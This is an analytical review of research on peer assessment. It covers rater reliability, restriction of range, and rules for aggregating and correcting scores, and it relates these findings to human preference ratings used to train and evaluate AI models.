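A correlation of about 0.65 fits two quite different accounts. On the optimistic account, peers judge the same thing as teachers and the rest is noise on both sides. On the pessimistic account, teachers' marks are fairly reliable, and peers see only part of what teachers see. Which one is right depends mostly on the reliability of the teacher's marks. This table takes the average of 0.63, keeps the peers' reliability at 0.756, and shows what the correlation would be if all the noise were removed:

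| Assumed reliability of the teacher | Ceiling | Correlation with the noise removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

If the teacher's marks have a reliability of 0.60, peers and teachers are judging almost the same thing, but if the reliability is 0.90, only 58% of the real variation in their judgements is shared (0.76 squared). The calculation is rough because the peers' reliability comes from one set of courses and the correlation from another. It also assumes that six students marked each piece in every study, but in some, such as Guest and Riegler's, only one did.

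The accounts differ in what would happen if several teachers marked each piece. Under the optimistic account, peers' marks should follow the teachers' average more and more closely as teachers are added, while under the pessimistic one the correlation should level off well below 1, however many teachers and students take part. Few researchers have paid several teachers to mark a large set of student work, so most of the evidence comes from a less direct test, which is whether peers agree with an expert as closely as another expert does. In the two courses where Cho and colleagues could check this, they found that peers did. The largest test of this kind comes from American high schools.

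### School pupils against exam graders

Schunn and colleagues recruited 28 teachers at 26 schools in 12 states and 1,215 of their Advanced Placement English students. The course ends in a national exam at roughly first-year university level. The students wrote essays analysing how the writer Richard Louv argues in a one-page passage about children's separation from nature, and five classmates marked each essay. The students used Peerceptiv, a later version of the SWoRD software, which hides the names of writers and reviewers.

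The researchers put much of their work into the rubric. The official exam guide distinguishes essays that analyse Louv's strategies "effectively", "adequately" or "inadequately", words that mean little to someone without the graders' training. The researchers split the guide into eight criteria and replaced the adverbs with things a student could look for. For rhetorical strategies, an essay earned 7 for analysing several subtle strategies, 5 for three or more obvious ones, 3 for only one or two, and 1 for discussing none. The students also had a 30- to 45-minute lesson on giving good feedback.

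Each teacher marked at least 15 of their own students' essays. The average peer mark correlated with the teacher's at about 0.4 to 0.6 on the separate criteria and almost 0.7 overall. Results were similar in high-performing and low-performing schools. Three experienced graders, trained by the organisation that runs the exam, then scored 100 of the essays with the official guide. The students' average and the teachers' marks both correlated with the graders' scores at around 0.5 or somewhat higher, with the students' correlation slightly higher.

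In a study by Schunn and colleagues, teenagers with a good rubric and a short lesson predicted an outside expert's marks about as well as their teachers did. This is impressive, but Schunn and colleagues go too far in concluding that the students' ratings were more valid than a single teacher's and just as valid as the expert graders'. The study used 100 essays, so the slight difference between the students' and teachers' correlations could easily be chance. It also can't show that students equalled the expert graders, because it measured validity against those graders' scores. The students were fairly strong and used to this kind of essay. Schunn has a significant financial interest in the company that provides Peerceptiv.

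A further reason not to conclude that students know as much as teachers is that the study compared the average of five students' marks with one teacher's mark, and averaging reduced the noise only in the students' marks. Suppose that teachers judge exactly what the exam graders judge, but with a reliability of 0.50, and that the students' average has a reliability of 0.80, but their idea of quality, with all noise removed, correlates only 0.80 with the graders'. Against a perfectly reliable panel of graders, the teacher would score √0.50, or 0.71, and the students 0.80 × √0.80, or 0.72, so they would look about equally good. But averaging five teachers' marks would raise the teachers' figure to 0.91, while no number of students could get above 0.80.

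So there is good evidence that peers nearly match one expert when marking ordinary essays with a clear rubric. This is useful because most students get only one expert's mark. But peers may still miss things an expert would notice.

### What beginners cannot see

Zhang and colleagues found one quality that beginners could hardly judge. Their study covered 118 students of English at a university in northeast China, in two courses taught by the same instructor. The 48 first-years wrote 300-word essays, and the 70 fourth-years wrote 1,000-word literature reviews. Each student reviewed four classmates' drafts in Peerceptiv. Two instructors marked each set of papers, and the average of their marks was the standard for comparison.

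The first-years' average ratings were about as reliable as the instructors', and they followed the instructors' ratings reasonably well on unity, support and coherence. On wording and sentence skills, the students agreed with one another, but their correlation with the instructors was close to zero. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the students were consistently missing the same kinds of mistakes. Similar wording across the essays doesn't explain the low correlation, since the instructors could tell the essays apart reliably.

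The fourth-years did much better on the equivalent part of their rubric, but they were judging something different. Their "low-level" criterion was whether citations and references followed American Psychological Association style, a short list of rules that anyone can look up. First-years had to judge the quality of the English while they were still learning the language. The study doesn't show how well fourth-years would have judged wording, so the difference between the groups is not clear evidence that people become better judges as they learn.

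In both the Chinese and the American study, novices tended to be better at judging arguments than at spotting small mistakes. The high school students judged the thesis and the analysis most consistently, and agreed least about whether an essay followed the conventions of standard written English. More raters might have helped with that disagreement, but not with the Chinese first-years' marks for wording, on which they already agreed. The Chinese students' ratings of their own reviewing ability would not have helped either, because they barely differed between the first-years (3.4 out of 5) and the fourth-years (3.5).

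In research cited in the University of Pittsburgh list, weaker students detected problems in classmates' work just as well as stronger students did, though their ratings were slightly too harsh. Their comments were equally helpful except on very specific problems that they also had in their own writing. This fits the Chinese results, since a student who doesn't know that a phrase is wrong will both write it and overlook it in a classmate's work.

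Guest and Riegler found that students whose own essays were ten marks better made marking errors about one mark smaller. Students were also slightly less accurate when the essay they were marking was better than their own, by about 0.7 marks for every ten marks of difference. Both effects are small, and the second is hard to separate from the first because weak students are more likely to be given an essay better than their own. The analysis also adjusts for whether the student had marked too high or too low by more than three marks, which is part of the error being explained. If the second effect is real, it matters more for AI than for classrooms, because a non-expert rating a language model's answers on law or medicine may regularly have to judge work far beyond what they could produce, while students seldom have to mark work far beyond what anyone in their class could produce.

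## The spread of quality among the items rated

Raters agree more about work that varies a lot in quality than about work of a similar standard. If students mark a set of essays that vary widely in quality and then a set that are all about equally good, their reliability may fall sharply even though they mark both sets equally carefully. Classroom results therefore apply to AI outputs only if the outputs vary in quality about as much as the students' work did, relative to the raters' errors.

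### The same raters with more similar papers

Let σ_q be the standard deviation of the papers' true quality and σ_e the standard deviation of one rater's error. Then:

Single-rater reliability = σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_e²)

This is the consistency version of the ICC, with σ_q² for V_papers and σ_e² for V_noise. If σ_q is 1 point and σ_e is 1.4 points, reliability is 1 / 2.96, or 0.34, the average in Cho and colleagues' undergraduate courses. If the same students mark papers that differ half as much (σ_q = 0.5), their typical error is still 1.4 points, but their reliability falls to 0.25 / 2.21, or 0.11.

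Averaging over more raters can make up for a narrower spread in quality. With six raters, the average has a reliability of 0.75 on the varied papers and 0.43 on the similar ones. Reaching 0.75 on the similar papers takes 24 raters, because halving the spread divides σ_q² by four, so the error variance of the average must also fall to a quarter.

| Spread of quality (σ_q) | Reliability of one rater | Reliability of six raters' average | Raters needed for 0.75 | Random pairs that two raters put in the same order |
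|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 2 | 73% |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 6 | 61% |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 24 | 54% |
| 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 95 | 51% |

Statisticians call this effect restriction of range. It also lowers validity, and it affects the teacher's marks as well as the students'. On the varied papers, the marks of six peers and a teacher whose reliability is 0.60 can again correlate at 0.67 at most. On the papers with half the spread, the teacher's reliability falls to 0.27 and the maximum correlation to 0.34, even though the peers and the teacher judge as accurately as before.

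A low correlation between ratings and expert marks can mean that the raters are inaccurate or that the items are similar in quality. Researchers could tell which is true by reporting the size of the raters' errors in points, but most report only the correlation.

### Evidence from 374 courses

*What predicts variation in reliability and validity of online peer assessment?* (Xiong, Schunn and Wu, 2023) covers 374 courses with 19,722 students, all on one online platform. The 3,907 reliability values had a mean of 0.36 and a median of 0.48. The 1,116 correlations between peers' and instructors' marks had a mean of 0.45 and a median of 0.51. Both means are below the medians because some of the values were very low.

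The researchers used a structural equation model, a set of linked regressions that can estimate whether one feature acts through another. Many features of the course, the task and the rubric affected agreement mainly by changing how much the work varied in quality. Where the spread in quality was one standard deviation wider, reliability was 0.63 standard deviations higher and validity 0.21 standard deviations higher, other measured features being equal.

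Part of the first path is arithmetic. If raters' errors stay the same size, a wider spread must raise reliability under the formula. The empirical finding is that real courses differ enough in spread for this to matter, and that students' errors don't grow enough with more varied work to cancel the benefit.

Even this finding needs some caution, because nobody can observe true quality directly. Researchers usually estimate its spread from marks, so if a class gives nearly every essay a 5 or a 6, the essays will seem very similar in quality even if they differ.

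It makes sense that spread affects validity less than reliability. In the example above, halving the spread cut a single rater's reliability by two-thirds but cut the correlation between the peers' average and the teacher's marks by only half, because averaging had already removed much of the noise. The correlation also varies a lot by chance when the instructor marks only a few papers. And more varied work doesn't bring students' marks closer to the teacher's if the students are looking for the wrong things.

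This explanation also fits two of the study's less intuitive results: agreement was lower on revised drafts than on first drafts, and lower in classes with high average scores. The weakest writers have the most to fix when they revise, so revised drafts are more alike and their remaining differences are harder to see. In high-scoring classes, where most papers deserve a 6 or a 7 out of 7, the scale has no room to separate a good paper from an excellent one. A teacher who looked only at reliability might wrongly conclude that the students had become careless raters, when agreement was lower because the work was better.

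The average correlation of 0.45 is well below the 0.63 to 0.69 in the meta-analyses, for two reasons. Each correlation covers a single rubric dimension, and peers tend to match experts less closely on one dimension than overall, as in Schunn and colleagues' high school study. The platform's data also cover ordinary courses, including badly run ones. For a teacher predicting agreement on one criterion in an ordinary course, 0.45 is probably the better guide.

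### Wide and narrow gaps between AI outputs

People who rate AI outputs usually choose between two answers, so what matters is the gap in quality between them. The fullest older figures come from *Llama 2* (2023), in which Meta describes collecting more than a million comparisons to train its chatbot. Raters chose the better of two answers and recorded how much better it was. Meta then tested how often its reward models picked the same answer as the rater, where guessing would score 50%:

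| Rater's description of the preferred answer | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

Meta also reports that people agreed with one another more when the answers were clearly different. The low figures at the bottom of the table aren't entirely due to the reward models, because a rater who is unsure may choose more or less at random, which no model can predict.

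In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of answers again after three days. They preferred the same answer 73.9% of the time if they had originally called it much better (46 comparisons), but only 58.6% of the time if they had called it slightly better (29 comparisons). With so few comparisons, the difference could easily be chance. Still, people reversed about a third of their choices overall, and differences in taste between people can't explain that. The researchers tested their models only on the "much better" pairs.

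Both studies rely on raters' own impressions of the gap. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, compared systems of different quality instead. They hired five people with advanced degrees, four of them specialists in computer science, to read long research reports by six AI systems. Each comparison of three reports took 45 to 50 minutes, and two people did each one. The two agreed on 55.0% of pairs of reports overall, 55.3% when the reports came from the two best systems, and 73.1% when they came from the best and the worst. Random guessing would produce less than 50% agreement, because the experts could declare ties, and it counted as a disagreement when only one of them did.

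Restriction of range is a natural explanation, since the experts were equally qualified throughout. But the 18-point difference is weaker evidence than it appears. Each figure is based on only about 40 pairs, because the 600 pairs were spread over 15 combinations of systems. The researchers also ranked the systems using the same experts' preferences, so the top and bottom systems were bound to be ones the experts tended to agree on. The difference was even larger for the language model that Hwang and colleagues tested as a judge, which agreed with the experts on 83.7% of pairs from the best and worst systems and 43.4% of pairs from the two best.

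Creative writing is even harder to rate consistently. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English and psychology compared 60 pairs of short stories written by OpenAI and DeepSeek models. Their agreement was 0.070 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An earlier study used the same criteria on stories that varied more in quality and found a reliability of 0.60.

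These numbers aren't directly comparable, since 0.60 is for averaged ratings and 0.070 is closer to a single-rater figure. By the Spearman–Brown formula, if each reader had a reliability of 0.070, the average of seven readers would have a reliability of about 0.35. That is still below 0.60, though forced choices also carry less information than scores. The researchers attribute the disagreement to small differences in quality and to readers wanting different things from a story. One reader preferred the reasoning-trained models 80% of the time, and another did so only 36.7% of the time. Stories that varied more in quality would reduce the effect of such tastes but not remove it.

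A wider gap in quality does not always make raters agree more. In MultiPref, disagreement between crowdworkers and specialists did not shrink as the gap between the models grew, which suggests that something other than noise caused it.

Restriction of range can also make reward models look worse than they are. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 25 ratings of each of 750 answers to open-ended requests. When they removed the answers with unusually high or low average ratings, reward models' scores correlated much less strongly with human ratings. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models had mostly trained on clearly different answers and so couldn't judge similar ones. This may be true, but removing the highest- and lowest-rated answers would lower the correlation for any imperfect scorer, including another group of people. The drop would show a special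 weakness in the models only if it were bigger than the narrower range alone would cause.

### How alike one model's answers are

One model's answers to the same prompt are likely to be similar. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that if several answers earn the same reward, a model can maximize its reward in training by always giving the same one. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but many studies have found that RLHF still makes outputs less diverse.

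Jiang and colleagues measured how similar a model's answers to the same prompt are by having 25 models answer each of 100 prompts 50 times. They converted the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then calculated the similarity between these lists. Unrelated answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8.

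Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated answers are too easy a comparison. Answers to the same question share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ, and 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas also scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues also had no human answers for comparison. But some excess similarity remained, since pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as same-question pairs with different ideas.

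Two texts can be similar in wording but not in quality, or the reverse. If two medical answers were identical except for a misplaced decimal point in the dose, a doctor could easily choose between them. Two poems could have nothing in common and be equally good.

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measures something closer to quality. Nine models each answered 497 prompts five times, and the researchers split the variation in how useful the answers were into four parts:

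| Source of variation in usefulness | Share |
|---|---|
| The prompt | 44% |
| One model being better than another overall | 7.4% |
| A model being better or worse on a particular prompt | 24% |
| Repeated answers from one model to one prompt | 25% |

Differences between prompts don't matter when a rater compares two answers to the same question. If both answers come from one model, only the 25% of the variance in the last row remains. If they come from different models, the two middle rows also count, for a total of about 56%. Mixing these nine models therefore makes the spread about 1.5 times as wide (the square root of 56/25), and a developer who used a single model would need about 2.3 times as many raters per pair for equally reliable labels. The true difference may be larger, because the 25% also includes any inconsistency in judging the answers.

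The contrast is greater on creative tasks. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 41% of the variation in output quality to the choice of model and about 11% to differences between repeated answers from the same model. On those figures, answers from a mix of models have roughly twice the spread in quality of repeated answers from one model.

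The large share of variation that comes from differences between prompts matters when people score answers one at a time. If some prompts are easier to answer well, raters can agree about which prompts received good answers and still disagree about which answer to a given prompt is better. Their reliability across prompts would then overstate how well they choose between two answers to the same prompt. The size of this effect depends on the dataset. *Poolwise* (2026) finds that differences between prompts account for about a quarter of the variation in human scores in HelpSteer, an early NVIDIA collection, and almost none in its successor, HelpSteer2.

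### Whether AI outputs vary less than student work

A single model that answers one prompt thirty times is more like one student writing the same essay thirty times than a class of thirty students, so its answers probably vary less than a class's. *CogGym* (2026), which tests people and models on cognition tasks, found that repeated answers from one model varied between 10% and 72% as much as answers from different people. This also compares one author with many, and it measures variation in the answers themselves, not in their quality.

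Comparing many models with many people is fairer. *The One-Word Census* (2026) cites research by Wenger and Kenett in which models' outputs on creativity tests were far more similar to one another than people's. So a mixture of models may still offer less variety of ideas than a class, though we can't infer from this how much the quality varies. Having the same raters mark student essays and AI outputs on one scale would settle the question, but nobody appears to have done this.

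Developers also partly control how much the outputs vary in quality. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) had people compare answers from six models, ranging from GPT-4, then the strongest, to LLaMA-13B, a small model without chat training. Those answers probably varied at least as much as the essays in most classes. By contrast, Meta took both answers in each pair from variants of its own model, and as the model improved, the share of pairs that raters called nearly equal rose sharply. AI outputs therefore probably vary less than student work when the pairs come from one recent model, but not when the collection mixes strong and weak models.

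Good answers may also be harder to tell apart than bad ones. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), two people scored each answer from 1 to 5 using a rubric and a model answer. They agreed most often about the worst answers and least often about the best, much like students marking high-scoring classes. A bad answer often has an obvious fault, but choosing between two good ones may depend on details only a specialist would notice.

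Developers could make rating easier by choosing pairs that differ more in quality. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) suggests comparing answers to different prompts, and proves that this widens the average gap and makes labels more accurate under fairly mild assumptions about how quality varies. The proof doesn't cover whether people can sensibly compare answers to different prompts, such as a good poem and a good answer to a tax question.

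A reward model also learns less from easy pairs about the choices it will have to make. Meta collected new comparisons from each version of its model because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on outputs unlike its training data. One of Meta's training methods generated several answers from the latest model and kept the one the reward model scored highest, so the reward model had to choose among similar answers. Meta still argues that accuracy on clearly different answers matters most for improving the chatbot.

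For those similar answers, developers need either many more raters or better ones. If raters make only random errors, one specialist whose errors are half as large as a non-expert's is as accurate as the average of four non-experts. In the earlier example, six such specialists could therefore replace 24 non-experts where the spread is 0.5. But non-experts may also share an error, such as a liking for long answers, which hiring more of them doesn't reduce. If that shared error has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the correlation between their average rating and true quality can be at most 0.89 when σ_q is 1, and 0.71 when it is 0.5.

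## Rater bias and rater noise, and the rules that correct scores for them

When several people have rated the same item, a teacher or developer needs an aggregation rule, a procedure for turning their ratings into one score. Simple rules treat all raters alike, while complex ones estimate which raters are severe or erratic and correct for it. The complex rules easily outperform simple ones in simulations, but in real classes they sometimes do no better than a plain average.

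The rules for correcting scores deal with two kinds of error. Rater bias is one rater's steady tendency to mark higher or lower than others, and rater noise is the unsystematic error that remains.

### The mean and the median

The mean uses every mark, and no other simple rule is as accurate when errors follow a normal distribution. But one extreme mark can move it a long way. If four raters give 70, 72, 74 and 20, the mean is 59, while the median is 71.

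The median gets this protection by ignoring some of the information in the marks. With normally distributed errors, its typical error is about 16% larger than the mean's with three raters and 9% larger with four. *Improving essay peer grading accuracy in MOOCs using personalized weights* (García-Martínez, Cerezo and colleagues, 2024) compared the two rules in an online philosophy course, where three students and the instructor marked each of 91 essays. The mean of the students' marks correlated with the instructor's at 0.52, and the median at 0.46. The median can also be badly wrong when two of the three marks are.

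The median has an advantage over the mean at the top of the scale. If one of six raters takes a point off a flawless paper, the median is still full marks, but the mean is lower.

Neither rule helps a student whose raters all happen to be severe. Correcting that mark requires some knowledge of the raters.

### Estimating scores and raters together

Piech and colleagues assume that each mark is the sum of three parts:

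Observed mark = true score + rater's bias + noise

The terms on the right are not known in advance, so the model starts with a prior for each, a rough expectation that it then revises using the data. True scores follow a normal distribution around the class average. Biases follow a normal distribution around zero, which assumes that the raters are fair on average. Each rater has a precision, equal to 1 divided by the variance of their noise, and the precisions follow a gamma distribution, which allows only positive values.

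Estimating a rater's bias requires the true scores of the papers they marked, which can themselves be estimated only by correcting for the bias of everyone who marked them. The computer therefore starts with a guess at the scores, such as the plain averages, and uses it to estimate each rater's bias and noise. It then uses those estimates to improve the scores, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

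Piech and colleagues estimated these quantities with two standard algorithms. Expectation–maximization gives one best estimate of each quantity. Gibbs sampling draws many plausible values, so it also shows how uncertain each estimate is. The two algorithms were almost equally accurate, but expectation–maximization took seven seconds and Gibbs sampling took about five minutes.

Suppose that the algorithm has already estimated the biases and noise of three raters who marked the same paper:

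| Rater | Mark | Bias | Corrected mark | Variance of noise | Weight (1/variance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | −5 | 75 | 100 | 0.01 |
| B | 80 | 0 | 80 | 25 | 0.04 |
| C | 90 | +12 | 78 | 100 | 0.01 |

The raw mean is 80. After subtracting each rater's bias, the mean is 77.7. But B is a steadier marker than A or C and deserves more weight. Weighting the corrected marks by precision gives:

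(0.01 × 75 + 0.04 × 80 + 0.01 × 78) / 0.06 = 78.8

De Alfaro and Shavlovsky (2013) prove in *CrowdGrader* that weights proportional to 1/variance are best if the raters' errors are independent. If two unbiased marks have noise variances v₁ and v₂ and weights w and 1 − w, the variance of the combined mark is w²v₁ + (1 − w)²v₂. This is smallest when w·v₁ = (1 − w)·v₂, which makes each weight proportional to 1/variance. In the example, weighting reduces the typical error from 5.0 points to 4.1.

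The prior acts like one more mark. If the class average is 70 and true scores have a variance of 100, the model adds a mark of 70 with a weight of 0.01, and the estimate becomes 77.6. The estimate moves further towards the class average when a paper has few marks or very noisy ones.

The model also shrinks its estimates of rater bias toward zero, and shrinks them more when a rater has marked fewer papers. Suppose that a rater's marks are on average 12 points above the estimated true scores of five papers. If the rater's noise has a variance of 100 and biases across the class have a variance of 25, the model estimates the bias at 6.7 points, because noise could account for part of the gap. After 50 papers with the same average gap, the estimate would be 11.1 points.

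### The gains in two online courses

Piech and colleagues tested the model on the peer marks from their two design courses. For each assignment, the platform had sent a few submissions to far more students than usual, about 160 on average. The researchers hid all the marks of one such submission, estimated the raters' biases and noise from the remaining data, and drew four of the hidden marks at random. They compared the model's grade from those four marks with the "true" grade, and repeated the draw 3,000 times for each submission. The baseline was the platform's rule, the median of the four marks.

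| | Median of four | Correcting for bias | Also estimating each rater's noise | Tying noise to the rater's own grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error, first course | 7.95 | 5.42 | 5.40 | 5.30 |
| Typical error, second course | 6.43 | 4.84 | 4.81 | 4.73 |
| Within 10 points, first course | 81% | 92% | 94% | 95% |
| Within 10 points, second course | 88% | 96% | 96% | 97% |

The errors are root mean square errors in percentage points. The full improvement is about a third in the first course and slightly less in the second. The version that corrects only for bias achieves about 95% of that improvement.

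Estimating each rater's noise barely helped. To find out why, the researchers generated artificial marks that fitted the model exactly. Even with these, the model couldn't estimate noise well from four or five marks per rater; it needed more than ten. The version in the last column does slightly better because it estimates only two numbers for the whole class, which describe how noise depends on a rater's own grade.

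These results are weaker evidence than they appear, mainly because the "true" grade was the average of all the students' marks, not the staff's mark. Piech and colleagues chose this average because they believed staff and students differed mostly where the rubric was ambiguous. The test therefore shows that the model helps to predict the average mark of 160 students from the marks of four. The choice of benchmark greatly affects the measured error. The researchers mention an estimate that 43% of submissions in the course received a grade more than 10 points from the staff's, but in their own test on the first course, the median was that far from the student average only 19% of the time.

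The baseline was also easy to beat. With normal errors, replacing the median of four with the mean would cut the typical error by about 8%. A prior would cut it further by pulling extreme grades towards the class average, without any information about individual raters. The bias-correcting version differs from the baseline in both these ways, so the 95% isn't all due to knowing which raters are severe. Finally, the test used only three to five submissions for each of the five assignments in each course.

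Using five marks per submission instead of four also reduced the model's error, from 5.30 to 4.19 in the first course and from 4.73 to 4.36 in the second. In both courses, this was a bigger gain than all the refinements beyond bias correction.

A platform could also use the model to find where an extra rater would help most. After two marks each, 15% of submissions had at least a 90% estimated probability that the model's grade was within 10 points of the true grade. After all the marks were in, 54% still fell short of that threshold. The platform could stop collecting marks for submissions that reach it early and send the spare raters to the others.

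### The Hamburg course

Sajjadi, Alamgir and von Luxburg (2015), in *Peer Grading in a Course on Algorithms and Data Structures*, tested similar models against staff marks. The 219 students in this compulsory University of Hamburg course worked in 79 groups of up to three. Over a semester they solved 19 exercises, such as designing an algorithm or proving that one had some property. After each deadline, the instructor posted a sample solution with marking criteria. Each student usually marked two other groups' submissions, so each submission received about six peer marks. Students also marked their own group's submission. One of six teaching assistants marked each submission too, and the researchers used these marks as the standard. Students had to mark reasonably well to pass the course.

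The researchers compared the mean and median with the bias-and-noise model, which they fitted to single exercises and to the whole semester. They also tried versions of the model that learned from some of the assistants' marks, and methods that used only rankings. No method did better than the mean, but on simulated data, the whole-semester model with four marks per submission was as accurate as the mean of nine marks.

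Sajjadi and colleagues considered several explanations. A lack of data is unlikely to be the cause, because each student gave about 57 marks over the semester, far more than the model needs in simulations. The model's assumptions were certainly wrong in places. Marks often bunched at the top of the scale, or had two peaks because many groups had solved only half of an exercise. But when the researchers simulated skewed scores and had a fifth of the raters mark at random, the model still beat the mean. Very few real students seemed to mark at random.

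The assistants' marks might have been too inconsistent to serve as a standard. The researchers had no submissions marked by two assistants, so they could show only that the assistants' marks had similar averages and spread. This is weak evidence, since the assistants may still have disagreed about individual papers. A simulation provides better evidence against this explanation, because the model kept its advantage when the researchers added random errors to the standard.

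The remaining explanations concern the kind of errors students made. Their biases were small, and few students marked more than 0.1 above or below their classmates on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their noise was much larger, with a standard deviation of at least 0.14 for more than half of the students.

Much of this noise came from students not understanding the material. A student may mark one proof perfectly and miss the flaw in the next, so a single reliability score is a poor guide to the accuracy of any particular mark. Restricting the test to easy exercises didn't help the model, because the mean was already accurate there. On the hard exercises, the largest errors were on submissions that many students had marked wrongly, and reweighting can't correct those errors.

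Correcting for severity can make scores less accurate. In Hamburg, students with better homework grades gave slightly lower marks (a correlation of −0.22), which the researchers attribute to these students finding more of the mistakes. A model that treats their lower marks as bias would raise them towards the marks of classmates who had missed the mistakes.

### How much bias there is to remove

Calculating the most that bias correction could achieve makes the two studies easier to reconcile. In the notation of the intraclass correlation, rater bias has a variance of V_raters and noise has a variance of V_noise. If each paper gets k randomly chosen raters, the mean's error has a variance of (V_raters + V_noise) / k, because averaging reduces bias as well as noise. Perfect knowledge of every rater's bias would lower this to V_noise / k. If b is the share of the error variance that comes from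 bias, this correction would multiply the typical error by √(1 − b).

| Share of error variance due to bias | Largest possible cut in the typical error | Plain mean with the same accuracy as four corrected raters |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 4.4 raters |
| 20% | 11% | 5 raters |
| 50% | 29% | 8 raters |

If few biases in Hamburg were larger than 0.1, their standard deviation was probably about 0.05. With noise of 0.14, bias then made up only about 11% of the error variance, and perfect correction would have reduced the error by 6%. Imperfect estimates of the biases could easily cancel such a small gain.

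Bias would have to make up more than half of the error variance for bias correction alone to explain the drop from 7.95 to 5.42 in the first online course. The students came from all over the world and were judging design work, so they may well have differed a lot in severity. But the change from a median to a model with a prior probably explains part of the drop.

Newer work suggests that small biases are common. Mignemi, Chen and Moustaki (2024), in *Unfolding the Network of Peer Grades*, fitted a more flexible model to data from two courses. One was an American biology course in which 212 students completed at least three of four assignments and about five classmates marked each submission. On the 7-point scale, biases had a standard deviation of 0.35 and noise had a typical variance of 0.63, so bias accounted for about 16% of the error variance.

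The other was an economics course in Oviedo, Spain, where ten of 108 students marked each answer. The researchers compared models by how well each predicted marks held back from the data. Compared with a model that treated raters as identical, allowing raters to differ in noise brought a very large improvement, but allowing them to differ in bias brought none. This reverses Piech and colleagues' result but fits their simulation, in which estimating noise took more than ten marks per rater.

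However, a model can predict other students' marks well without matching an expert's. In the biology course, generous raters appeared to be the most consistent, with a correlation of −0.74 between a rater's bias and the logarithm of their noise variance. The scale's upper limit is a simpler explanation for this than generosity making raters more consistent. The average mark was 5.4 out of 7, so a generous rater's marks cluster near the top, where they can't vary much. A model that weights raters by consistency would then give the generous ones the most weight.

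### Weighting raters by agreement with the group

Other rules weight raters only by how close their scores are to the consensus, without fitting the full model. Paul and colleagues found such weights in 27 of the 122 studies they reviewed. This approach needs no marking by staff.

Hamer, Ma and Kwong (2005), in *A Method of Automatic Grade Calibration in Peer Assessment*, start from the plain average of each essay's marks. They weight each rater in inverse proportion to the average squared gap between that rater's marks and these averages. They then recalculate the averages with the new weights and repeat both steps, usually four to six times.

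In a small example of the method, three raters roughly agree about four essays and a fourth gives every essay a 5. The best essay gets 10, 10, 9 and 5, for a plain average of 8.5. The method gives the careless rater a weight of 0.6 and raises the grade to 8.9. But it also gives one of the other raters a weight of 3.6 and the remaining two only 1.1 each, although all three marked sensibly.

Weighting raters by their agreement with the consensus creates a feedback loop. A rater with a high weight pulls the consensus towards their own marks, which makes them look more accurate and increases their weight further. In the extreme case, one rater has all the weight and agrees perfectly with a consensus that consists only of their own marks. Hamer and colleagues limit this by letting weights above twice the average grow only slowly. De Alfaro and Shavlovsky's method reduces it by comparing each rater's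 mark with a consensus calculated from the other raters' marks.

Both methods work well on artificial data. De Alfaro and Shavlovsky simulated 50 students who each marked six pieces of work, with noise that varied a lot from student to student. Their method cut the error by a factor of three to four compared with the plain average.

In real programming courses, the method matched the staff's marks better than the plain average did in an Android course and a Java course, but worse on two assignments in a C++ course. The C++ course also allowed a test that needs no staff marks. Members of the same team had each submitted identical code, so an accurate rule should give both copies the same grade. Across 58 such pairs, the mean squared difference was 1.40 with the plain average and 1.28 with the weighted one. That is a small gain in reliability, and the test can't show whether the grades were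 right.

De Alfaro and Shavlovsky attribute the weak results to errors that weren't specific to particular students. In the C++ course, their informal analysis found that the largest source of disagreement was code that wouldn't compile on a classmate's computer. Students at first had to enter a mark to get credit for a review, so they gave very low marks to code they couldn't run. The researchers solved this by letting students decline a review and explain why. After that, the instructor had to mark no more than 1% of submissions because every reviewer had declined them.

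*Systematic Review of Approaches to Improve Peer Assessment at Scale* (Ravikiran, 2020) describes another classroom test, which used 378 student reviews of six programming assignments. In that test, Hamer and colleagues' method was barely more accurate than the mean of three reviews.

### Weighting raters by what they know

Students who understand the subject should mark it better, so another approach is to weight raters by their own performance. Walsh (2014), in *The PeerRank Method for Peer Assessment*, weights each student's marks by the grade that student receives from classmates. Those grades depend on the graders' own grades in turn, much as Google's PageRank algorithm ranks a web page by the rank of the pages that link to it. The method repeats the calculation until the grades stop changing. Each student's final grade is then:

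Grade = sum of (each rater's grade × the mark they gave) / sum of the raters' grades

A generalised version also rewards students for marking accurately. Walsh tested it only on simulated data, where it often halved the error of the plain average.

The simulation's design favours this result. Walsh assumes that a student whose true grade is 70% marks each question correctly 70% of the time. If a classmate answers seven of ten questions correctly, this student will on average recognise 4.9 of the seven correct answers and wrongly accept 0.9 of the three incorrect ones, giving a mark of 5.8. The plain average is therefore too low, however many raters there are. In the generalised version, with Walsh's settings, half of the final grade is the weighted mark and the other half is a score for accurate marking. The accuracy score tends to be high and partly offsets the shortfall, so some of the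 improvement does not come from choosing better raters.

García-Martínez and colleagues tested both versions on real essays. Scores from the original version correlated at 0.51 with the instructor's marks, no better than the plain mean at 0.52. Scores from the generalised version correlated at only 0.38, which makes sense because the instructor was judging the essay, while half of the generalised version's grade reflected something else.

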